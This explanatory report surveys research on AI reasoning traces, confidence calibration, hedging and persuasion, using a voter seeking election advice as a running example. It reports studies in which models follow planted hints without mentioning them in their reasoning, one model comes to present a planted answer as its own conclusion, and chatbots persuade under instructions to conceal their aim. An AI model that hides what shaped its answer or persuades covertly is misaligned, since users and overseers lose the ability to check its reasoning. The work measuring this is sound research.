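Nobody can tell whether a reasoning trace is faithful just by reading it. Researchers therefore introduce an influence on the answer and check whether the trace mentions it. *CRoS* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which researchers pick questions that the model answers correctly, add a hint that suggests a wrong answer, and ask again. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, so a faithful trace should mention it.

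Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly, and the hint makes it change its answer on 40 of them. If the trace mentions the hint's influence in 10 of those 40 cases, the faithfulness score is 10 ÷ 40 = 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, so a model that rarely follows hints can have a low score and still give few answers with a hidden influence.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of faithfulness test in 2023. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported scores of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, which scored between 39.7% and 89.9%, so low faithfulness is not a fixed feature of reasoning models.

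The score also depends on the hint. In Young's test, the models mentioned only 53.9% of hints that appealed to sycophancy, the tendency to go along with an answer the user suggests. Young also cites a test on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The scoring method matters too, since three automatic methods differed by up to 12.9 percentage points on the same cases.

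Young then searched for words that referred to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and nobody had asked the models to list their influences. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually see no mention of the hint.

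Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) report the newest test, from October 2026, in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. They gave each of eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, 60 difficult science questions that it could usually answer. Simple hints put a wrong answer in the text around the question, while complex hints gave a rule that the model had to work through to find the wrong answer.

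All eleven models followed simple hints, often without mentioning them. Dhoot and colleagues measured how often a model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then subtracted how often it gave that answer when there was no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the difference was close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but nearly always mentioned them in its reasoning.

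Emmons and colleagues had predicted this in 2025. If a model can't work out a hint without writing down the steps, the steps will appear in the trace. But it can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it.

Dhoot and colleagues also tested successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate stages. After an early stage of training, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that it conflicted with the planted one, and openly switched to the planted answer. After a later stage, it switched less often, but when it did, it tended to justify the planted answer as if it were its own conclusion, so a reader would have no reason to suspect a hint.

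Anthropic doesn't release Claude's raw reasoning traces, so unless the researchers had special access, they were reading a summary. If the summary doesn't mention a hint, Claude may not have mentioned it in its reasoning, or the summarising model may have left it out. The difference matters to someone studying Claude, but a user is missing the same information either way.

None of these tests involved political advice. If their results carry over to it, simple influences are the most likely to be missing from a trace. A model can favour the candidate the user seems to like, or the one its sources mention most, without writing out any reasoning. Predicting who will come third in a primary takes several steps, so a trace is more likely to include them.

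### Do traces help people reject wrong answers?

In a study published in May 2026, Palod and colleagues tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning helps people who can't check an answer themselves. They recruited high-school graduates through Prolific and assigned 25 to each of five conditions. Each participant judged DeepSeek R1's answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very competitive Indian entrance exam. The researchers chose four right answers and four wrong ones, and paid participants 25 cents for each correct judgment.

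One group saw only the answer. Each other group also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace by GPT-4o mini, a post-hoc explanation arguing that the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation giving reasons for and against it. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote both kinds of explanation.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct judgments | Accepted answers that were wrong |
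|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 46.7% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 44.8% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 64.6% | 47.8% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 41.6% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

The column for wrong answers rejected is calculated from the paper's other figures. Because half of the answers were wrong, the share of correct judgments is the average of the first two columns. For traces, this gives 2 × 60.4 − 76.0 = 44.8%. Slightly different figures in another of the paper's tables give 46.0% for traces and 45.8% for the answer alone. So traces made almost no difference to how often people rejected wrong answers.

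In Palod and colleagues' study, showing a trace with the answer, rather than the answer alone, raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by about 2. If traces had only been persuasive, both would have risen by similar amounts. The figures therefore don't support their conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative". They conclude the same about one-sided explanations, and say that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

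People who saw traces and people who saw two-sided explanations were equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the trace group accepted more of both. Which display is better therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right 80% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, they would judge 69.8% of answers correctly with traces and 64.8% with two-sided explanations. Two-sided explanations would do better if the AI were wrong more than half the time, or if accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

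The paper also reports a combined score that gives extra weight to avoiding wrong answers. Two-sided explanations score highest at 0.606, and traces score 0.589. But calculating the score for traces from the figures in the same table gives 0.608.

Palod and colleagues also write that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in their table, this share was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw only the answer. They attribute this to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but the other groups had the same limited knowledge, so it can't explain the difference.

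With so few participants, even these differences may be due to chance. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers. The two-sided group rejected about 6 percentage points more of them than the answer-only group, but the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points and would be larger after accounting for each person judging several answers. The 6.6-point gap in correct judgments has a margin of error of about 10 points. Two-sided explanations had the best results on wrong answers and deserve a larger test, but this study is too small to show that they work.

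On problems that participants said they couldn't solve, those who saw a trace made the most correct judgments (58.9%), compared with 56.7% for two-sided explanations and 46.7% for the answer alone. On problems they thought they might solve with more time, participants did slightly better with two-sided explanations than with traces. These groups are smaller still, so I wouldn't put much weight on the rankings.

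Participants also said that 83.0% of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the traces. Yet the one-sided explanations came from a model that hadn't produced the answer, while the traces were the text DeepSeek R1 wrote while working out the answer.

Participants' sense of understanding was also a poor guide to accuracy. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% of them correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A confusing trace may have been a sign that the problem was hard for DeepSeek R1. If so, a summary that tidies up the trace could remove a useful warning.

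### When the user knows something the AI doesn't

Voters know things a chatbot doesn't, such as how much they care about housing or what a candidate was like at a local meeting. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people still use such knowledge after reading an AI's reasoning.

In one study, 752 people predicted which job candidates would be hired. Participants saw each candidate's scores for education and experience, made a prediction, read a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then gave a final answer. In the last 20 of 40 rounds, they also saw a score for personality fit, which influenced hiring the most. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this score.

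In these rounds, people knew the AI was missing the most important fact, but seeing its reasoning still made them more willing to follow it. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning, and 81.7% with a longer version.

The extra score improved accuracy by 18.2% for people who saw no reasoning, 16.2% for those who saw the brief version, and 15.0% for those who saw the longer one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge. This is probably true to some extent, but they measured each group's improvement from its own starting point. Reasoning had already made people slightly more accurate in the earlier rounds, which left less room for improvement, so a smaller gain doesn't necessarily mean they ended up less accurate.

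The 4-point effect on agreement is small, but it could matter to someone like Taylor. If local campaigners had told her that Bass was safe, well-written reasoning based on older polls might have persuaded her to ignore them.

### Missing steps are harder to notice than mistakes

Readers can often find a mistake in an AI's reasoning if the reasoning is shown and easy to follow. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning by GPT-5 in six formats and put a deliberate error in some of it. With plain step-by-step text, participants located 95.5% of the errors and wrongly flagged 7.7% of the sound reasoning. With the most popular format, a plan followed by the steps to carry it out, they located only 57.1% of the errors and wrongly flagged 19.2% of the sound reasoning.

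Each percentage is based on about 25 judgments, so the gap in false alarms could be due to just three people. The gap in locating errors is harder to dismiss. It suggests that developers shouldn't choose a format just because users like it.

These problems had correct answers, whereas many political questions depend on values. None of the experiments on reasoning displays described here used political advice. The closest is an experiment on moral judgments in *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 800 participants saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, and an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable.

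GPT-4V wrote the reasoning, and the researchers checked that it was sound. They then left some of it unchanged and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail that wasn't in the picture or text. They also varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "seems" in a hedged version and phrases such as "without doubt" in a confident one. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

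| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average agreement | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About 60% of people didn't notice a missing step, compared with about a third for the other two flaws. Some participants may have thought the missing step was too obvious to mention, or that leaving it out wasn't an error. But AI models had the same weakness when the researchers asked them to find the errors. Omissions were also the most common flaw in the unaltered reasoning of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

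This is a serious limitation for political advice, because leaving out one side's facts is enough to slant an answer, as in the rent control example. Unlike a contradiction, a missing argument gives the reader nothing to notice.

Contradictions and invented details lowered trust by about a full point on the seven-point scale, so people did react to the flaws they could see. Park and colleagues' claim that users often equate trust with agreement, regardless of flaws in the reasoning, is therefore too strong. People who reported an error also agreed with the verdict less. Some may have changed their minds after finding an error, while others may have disliked the verdict and looked harder for errors.

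Confident wording made people report fewer errors. They reported an error in 40.5% of cases when the tone was confident, 47.0% when it was neutral and 50.4% when it was hedged. These figures appear to include cases where the reasoning was sound, so part of the drop may be fewer false alarms. But the effect was largest for missing steps, which people were already bad at noticing. Tone had no clear effect on agreement or trust, so a study that measured only those would have missed the drop in reported errors.

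### "Thinking" that isn't reasoning

A chatbot can also display text that looks like reasoning but is unrelated to how it produced the answer. Cox and colleagues tested such text in the personal-support experiment mentioned earlier, published in January 2026. GPT-4o wrote the short statements of intent or expertise that participants saw as "thinking". A separate prompt, identical for all 234 participants, produced the advice.

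When the chatbot's visible thinking emphasised expertise, participants rated the chatbot 71.6 out of 100 on average for understanding and trust, compared with 61.7 when they saw no thinking. When it emphasised emotional support, they rated the chatbot's warmth 4.71 out of 7 instead of 4.01. One participant said the thinking confirmed that "its information was based on what it considered reliable sources", though the example answers in the paper don't name any sources.

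The pause may have contributed to these ratings. The thinking stayed on screen for five seconds before the advice appeared, and several participants took the delay as a sign that the chatbot was considering their problem carefully. Others found it irritating or thought the sympathy was fake. Some participants who read the emotional version were disappointed that the advice was ordinary.

An election chatbot could easily display a similar statement, such as "I aim to give balanced information based on nonpartisan analysis." Users would learn nothing from this apparent intent disclosure unless the company had instructed the system to give balanced, nonpartisan information. If the statement raised trust as much as the expertise statements did, it would also raise trust in slanted answers.

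### A record or an argument?

An AI's reasoning can be useful as a record of how it reached an answer or as an argument that the user can assess. Hint tests measure only how accurate the record is, and an inaccurate record can still contain a sound argument.

Suppose Claude recommended Bass mainly because its sources mentioned her most often, but wrote in its reasoning that polls showed Raman safely ahead and Bass level with Pratt. This would misrepresent why Claude recommended Bass. But if the polls were real and recent, Taylor could check them and vote for Bass for a good reason. Reasoning that accurately shows how Claude reached its recommendation could also be bad, for example if it relied on a poll from before Pratt entered the race.

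A flawed argument can look convincing even when the judge has the correct answer. Li and colleagues used a jury of three OpenAI models to grade other models' analyses of security flaws in computer code. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, but rejected only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. In one case, it accepted a plausible but technically impossible account of how a program would fail. Because the judges were AI models, the result doesn't show how well people would do.

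Faithfulness matters more for political advice than for the science questions on which researchers usually test it. A valid argument from true premises proves an exam answer correct, however the model found the argument, but a contested question may have good arguments for several answers. A model could make an equally good case for Bass or Raman to suit the user. Only a faithful record of its reasoning would show whether Taylor's politics, the company's instructions or the choice of sources had determined which case it made.

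Taylor could test for some of these influences without seeing a trace. She could open a new conversation, leave out her politics, and ask which candidate is likely to come third. If the estimate changed, something other than the evidence might be affecting it. She would need to repeat the question, though, because answers also vary by chance. A change in the recommendation would be less worrying, because she wanted advice that fitted her values.

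One advantage of two-sided explanations is that they can be useful even if they aren't faithful. A two-sided explanation of the advice to vote for Bass could have raised the possibility that Bass was already safe, and Taylor could then have looked for evidence of that. But Palod and colleagues tested such explanations only on questions with a right answer. On a contested question, the model also has to choose which objections to include, and Park and colleagues' results suggest that readers would often not notice if it left out the most important one.

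## How should an AI tell users what it does not know?

Users often miss what an AI's reasoning leaves out, so they depend on the system to tell them what it does not know. It can give a confidence level such as "85% confident", hedge inside the answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", or state its limits. Any of these might make users more cautious. But to help them reject wrong answers without also rejecting right ones, warnings have to appear more often on the wrong ones.

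### What "80% confident" should mean

Model calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 80 of them are right. The table uses invented numbers to compare such a model with an overconfident one.

| Stated confidence | Answers given | Right, if well calibrated | Right, if overconfident |
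|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 65 |
| 95% | 100 | 95 | 75 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. It is zero for the well-calibrated model and (10 + 15 + 20) ÷ 3 = 15 points for the overconfident one.

A model can be well calibrated without showing users which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that a model could state its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. A model that was right 78% of the time and always stated 78% confidence would have zero calibration error, but it would give its right and wrong answers the same confidence.

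### How well calibrated are current models?

The best recent models are fairly well calibrated on short questions, but their confidence tends to exceed their accuracy when the questions are hard. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. They were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. In one task, they guessed to within a year how long a person of a given age and sex would live. Their average confidence was 34%, but the guesses had a 10% chance of being right.

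None of the calibration tests described here used political questions. If the pattern also holds for political questions, overconfidence will be worst on local elections, where a model has little information.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time, with a calibration error of 7 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right more often, at 83%, with an error of 9 points. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right 71% of the time, with an error of 5 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right only 55% of the time, with an error of 34 points, even though it was one of the newer models. A company that builds a voter guide on a small, cheap model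 therefore can't assume that its confidence figures are as good as a larger model's.

The paper's main measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Five models scored worse than the 0.19 expected from guessing at random and stating 25% confidence, but even a perfectly calibrated model can do so. A model that was right 60% of the time and always stated 60% confidence would score 0.24. The calibration error is a better guide here.

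A newer model did much worse on a harder task. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) compared its estimates with the results on 87 of them. The model's average estimate was 62%, but it solved only nine problems, or 10%. Its estimates still helped to rank the problems. It solved three of the eight that it rated at 80–89% and two of the 42 that it rated at 50–59%.

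Part of this overconfidence comes from choosing problems for their high estimates, since many of those estimates will be too high. Predicting whether one can solve an open problem also differs from judging a finished answer. But the result shows that a confidence figure can be far too high as a probability and still help someone decide what to check first.

A model can also decline to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) compares AI models on difficult factual questions, using an index that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. In November 2025, the best models scored barely above zero. On a more recent leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48. Some of this rise may come from models knowing more rather than guessing less. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly and scores 46, which implies that it still gets about 22% wrong.

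### "85% confident" of what?

People can misunderstand even a well-calibrated confidence figure. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 about mock-ups of a chatbot answering a medical question. All of them wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what the number meant. Some read it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer matched its source. One took high confidence as a sign that the chatbot had already checked its answer: "you double-checked, you verified". Several switched between meanings during the same interview.

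How users interpret a confidence figure affects whether they check the answer. Suppose a chatbot says it is 85% confident that a ballot measure would cost $300 per household. A voter who reads this as a 15% risk of error might look up the official estimate. A voter who thinks the chatbot has already checked the estimate has no reason to look it up, and one who thinks the figure means the chatbot agrees with its source may not ask whether the source is reliable.

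The interviewees wanted the chatbot to explain how it had arrived at its confidence, and often wanted sources too. One suggested marking the parts of the answer that most needed checking. Li and Aral found that such highlighting lowered trust, but lower trust can be appropriate if the marked passages are often wrong.

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 947 said they verified answers some of the time, 14 said they always did, and 39 said they never did. They most often looked for more information online, reviewed the chatbot's sources, or checked what other people had said online. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common methods. These answers are self-reported, and browsing data suggest that few people open cited sources in everyday use.

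Respondents also rated how important it would be to know when a chatbot was not confident. Health ranked highest at 79%, followed by legal matters (77%) and finance (72%). Everyday information was at 59%, and role-playing and games came last at 42%. Civic and voting information fell in the middle of the ten topics, between 59% and 72%, so most users want this information for voting, though not as much as for health. The end-users in Smith and colleagues' study also valued confidence indicators far more than they encountered them.

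### What confidence indicators do to trust

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer to a gardening, physics or medical question. The answer was right or wrong, and came with sources, a confidence indicator, both or neither. The indicator showed high or low confidence (85% or 30% in the percentage version) regardless of whether the answer was right.

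Participants who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for low confidence. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so an arbitrary indicator affected people's judgment as much as the answer's actual correctness did. Most of the interviewees had preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", but percentages earned the lowest trust of all the displays in the experiment.

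Once the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust, but correctness made a very large one. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Trust fell most after confident errors, though part of that larger drop may reflect the higher ratings that confident answers had received at the start.

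Someone who knows an answer is wrong doesn't need an estimate of whether it is, so it makes sense that the indicators stopped mattering. But voters seldom learn whether an answer is right before they vote, so the small initial effect is the relevant one for political advice. A company may also face few consequences for overconfident answers about politics, because users rarely find out when those answers are wrong.

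The experiment measured what people thought of a screenshot, not whether they followed advice. Because the indicators were unrelated to accuracy, the experiment also can't show how much a well-calibrated indicator would help.

### "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that did measure reliance. In September 2023, the researchers asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw an AI's answers, four of which were wrong. In one group, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with a phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed these hedges at random, and everyone could search the internet.

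Adding "I'm not sure" to an AI's answers reduced people's agreement with the AI from 81% to 75% and raised the share of questions they answered correctly from 64% to 73%. The improvement came mainly from questions the AI got wrong. People who had no AI did slightly better, answering 74% correctly.

| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
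| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| "I'm not sure" group, answers without the hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| "I'm not sure" group, answers with the hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| "It's not clear" group, answers without the hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| "It's not clear" group, answers with the hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

(The "No AI" row covers the same questions, although those participants saw no AI answers.)

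Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" have stronger effects than impersonal ones such as "It's not clear." Only "I'm not sure" produced a significant change compared with the AI that never hedged. But agreement and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two phrases, and within its own group, "It's not clear" made a bigger difference to the answers it was attached to than "I'm not sure" did in its group. I would treat the choice between them as open.

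Hedging can also make people less accurate. "I'm not sure" raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 when the AI was right. With effects of that size, hedges placed at random improve overall accuracy only if more than about 26% of the AI's answers are wrong (3.0 ÷ (3.0 + 8.4)). For "It's not clear", the threshold is about 43%. Hedges that appeared mostly on wrong answers would help at much lower error rates, so calibration matters more than wording. Companies may still be reluctant to add hedges, because people who saw "I'm not sure" were less willing to use the system in future.

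Later research has confirmed a trade-off. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. Drawing on their own interviews, Warren and colleagues add that people may not share the designer's idea of what confidence means.

### Learning from a track record

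People might also learn when to trust a chatbot by using it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

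The table shows how often participants adopted the AI's answer to the fifth question. "Feedback" means they learned the right answer after each conversation.

| Participants' view on the fifth question | Feedback | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

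(The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.)

Without feedback, participants followed an AI that had always been wrong about as often as one that had always been right. Unsure participants in this group rated the always-wrong AI as making more errors, but this didn't change how often they followed it. With feedback, participants relied much less on an AI with a bad record. But when the AI had a good record, two-thirds of them gave up a right answer after the AI disagreed.

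In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, people adopted the AI's answer in 83% of conversations and a human adviser's in 65%. When the AI disagreed with them in the first conversation, they adopted its answer just as often. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI and lose it only when they learn of mistakes.

For confident participants with feedback, the difference between a good record and a bad one was 46 points. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, "I'm not sure" changed agreement by 6 points. The two experiments are too different for an exact comparison, but people seem to learn much more from confirmed mistakes than from a hedge. But a hedge can warn them about a particular answer before they act on it.

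Voters can get feedback on only some advice. Someone who arrives at a closed polling place learns too late that the hours they were given were wrong. They may never learn that a chatbot misdescribed a candidate's record, and whether a policy was a good idea may never be settled. Jones and colleagues are also unsure that their results apply to politics, where people's views can be part of their identity. Their AI was deliberately misleading in many conversations, whereas an ordinary chatbot usually makes mistakes by accident.

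Published audits might partly replace personal feedback on an AI system's accuracy. Jones and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied more on systems that researchers had described as more accurate. But an audit of a chatbot's answers about voting rules would provide little evidence of whether it describes candidates fairly.

### Disclaimers, referrals, cut-off dates and refusals

The most familiar way to disclose an AI's limits is a general disclaimer, such as the one Michael and colleagues quote from ChatGPT: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Like a confidence score of 78% on every answer, this disclaimer appears with right and wrong answers alike, so it can make people more careful in general but can't help them decide which answers to check.

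Jones and colleagues gave participants a similar warning, that the adviser "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically. The warning wasn't enough, since unsure participants who received no feedback still followed the AI nearly 90% of the time. The experiment had no group without the warning, so it can't show whether the warning helped a little or not at all.

A referral sends the user to an expert or official source. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, every medical answer advised consulting a professional, including one that recommended a starting dose five times too high. The referral therefore could not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants trusted medical answers less than gardening and physics answers, perhaps because of the referral or because people are more careful about medicine. For voting rules, referring people to the election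 office makes sense because officials can settle the question. Google's lists of election links are similar, but users must find the answer themselves.

A knowledge cut-off date is more specific because it shows users which events a model has to look up. But once the model searches, its answer may combine a news story from yesterday with a rule from two years ago, so one date no longer describes the whole answer. When models gave Arizona's old signature deadline, the date of the rule would have been a more useful warning than the model's cut-off date. None of the experiments described here tested whether users notice either kind of date.

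A user who sees only "I can't help with that" can't tell whether the system lacks the information or is following a rule. In ConfidenceBench, models from OpenAI and Google's Gemini 2.5 family sometimes refused to quote a particular word from a book, mostly because of copyright. Claude and Gemini 3 models almost never refused and stated low confidence instead. The reason for a refusal matters to someone who rewords the question, as Mia Taylor did, because rewording can get around a rule but might lead a system that lacks the information to guess.

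There is better evidence that people notice a warning inside the answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who saw "It's not clear" in an answer spent 2.2 minutes on the question, compared with 1.8 minutes on questions without the hedge. They also said they had used the AI's answer less often. ChatGPT gave Adam Johnson this kind of warning about one candidate's missing information.

### What can be uncertain about a contested question

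An adviser may be unsure about a contested question because facts are missing, because experts dispute the evidence, or because the answer depends on values. Confidence indicators work best for missing facts. For example, if a chatbot found no statement from a candidate on rent control, it could say so and list where it had looked. It could also give Taylor a percentage chance that Bass would come third, which the election result would later help test.

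A percentage is less informative when experts disagree. Suppose half of the economists who have studied a rent control measure are 90% sure it would reduce building, and the other half think the chance is 10%. The average is 50%, the same figure a chatbot might give if nobody had studied the measure. Voters would learn more from a short account of what the two groups disagree about and why.

Confidence percentages don't apply to a clash of values. "I'm 70% confident that you should vote for rent control" has no clear meaning, because no later event could show whether the advice was right, and so a model can't be well or badly calibrated on it. A model could be 70% confident that a measure fits the priorities a voter has described, but then it should say that the number refers to that fit.

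Hedges can also suggest the wrong kind of uncertainty. Kim and colleagues asked participants why the AI had expressed doubt. Those who saw "I'm not sure" were more likely to blame the AI's limitations (21%, compared with 7% for "It's not clear"). Those who saw "It's not clear" were more likely to think that the sources conflicted or were unreliable, or that the question was hard (52%, compared with 41%). A few participants thought the AI was avoiding liability. "I'm not sure" is therefore a better fit when the AI lacks facts, and "It's not clear" when the evidence is disputed.

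Neither phrase suits a clash of values, because both imply that a better AI or more research could settle it. If a voter cares about both current tenants and people still looking for a home, a chatbot could explain that the choice depends on how much weight she gives each group, and give confidence figures only for predictions of what would happen to their rents.

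## Does disclosure weaken an AI's power to persuade?

A landlords' association could instruct a chatbot to win over a voter who asks about a rent control measure. The chatbot could give her good sources, sound reasoning and honest confidence figures, and its answer would still steer her, even if every fact in it were true. Hedges and statements of the chatbot's limits wouldn't reveal the association's purpose. Researchers have tested whether two other notices, identity disclosure and intent disclosure, protect people.

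### Persuading with facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with 19 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, between December 2024 and May 2025. They told each model to argue for a position and gave it one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values, or presenting facts and evidence. The facts strategy worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point.

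The number of claims seems to matter for human persuaders too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that people who made more checkable claims were more persuasive, and that the number of claims could account for much of AI's advantage over humans.

With the facts strategy, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other strategies, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The facts strategy therefore gave users roughly twice as many accurate claims, but at least four times as many inaccurate ones. In the most persuasive set-ups, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

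The errors don't seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but didn't change more minds. So a long list of claims can persuade people whether or not the claims are true. A disclosure that made users more wary could therefore be useful even with a chatbot that never lies on purpose.

### Labelling the chatbot as an AI

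*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested both kinds of disclosure in late July 2026, days before Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to require chatbots to identify themselves as AI. Each of 1,500 UK adults rated their support for one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with GPT-5.6 Terra, and rated the policy again. The chatbot argued for the policy using the facts strategy from the earlier experiments, under instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The chatbot and its instructions were the same for all participants, and only the notice varied.

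| Group | Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|---|
| Control (509 people) | None | 12.6 points |
| AI label (494) | A card before the chat and a banner during it, identifying the chatbot as an AI | 13.1 points |
| Intent disclosure (497) | The same label, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no significant difference, but a study can miss a real effect, so the researchers used an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided that a difference of less than 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter. They then tested separately whether the difference was above −3.7 and whether it was below +3.7. A result passes both tests at the 5% level if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those limits. Using a model that allows for differences between the issues, they estimated the label's effect at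 0.06 points, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08, so it passed both tests. The label may still have reduced persuasion, but probably by no more than about 2 points, a sixth of the shift in the control group.

The simplest explanation is that people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% to 99% said they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of the control group wrongly remembered seeing an AI label. People also noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who saw it recalled it afterwards.

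This can't be the whole explanation for every kind of message, though. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested written policy arguments, where readers can't easily tell who the author is. Nearly 95% of participants shown a label naming an AI or human author believed it, but the labels didn't significantly change how much the messages persuaded them.

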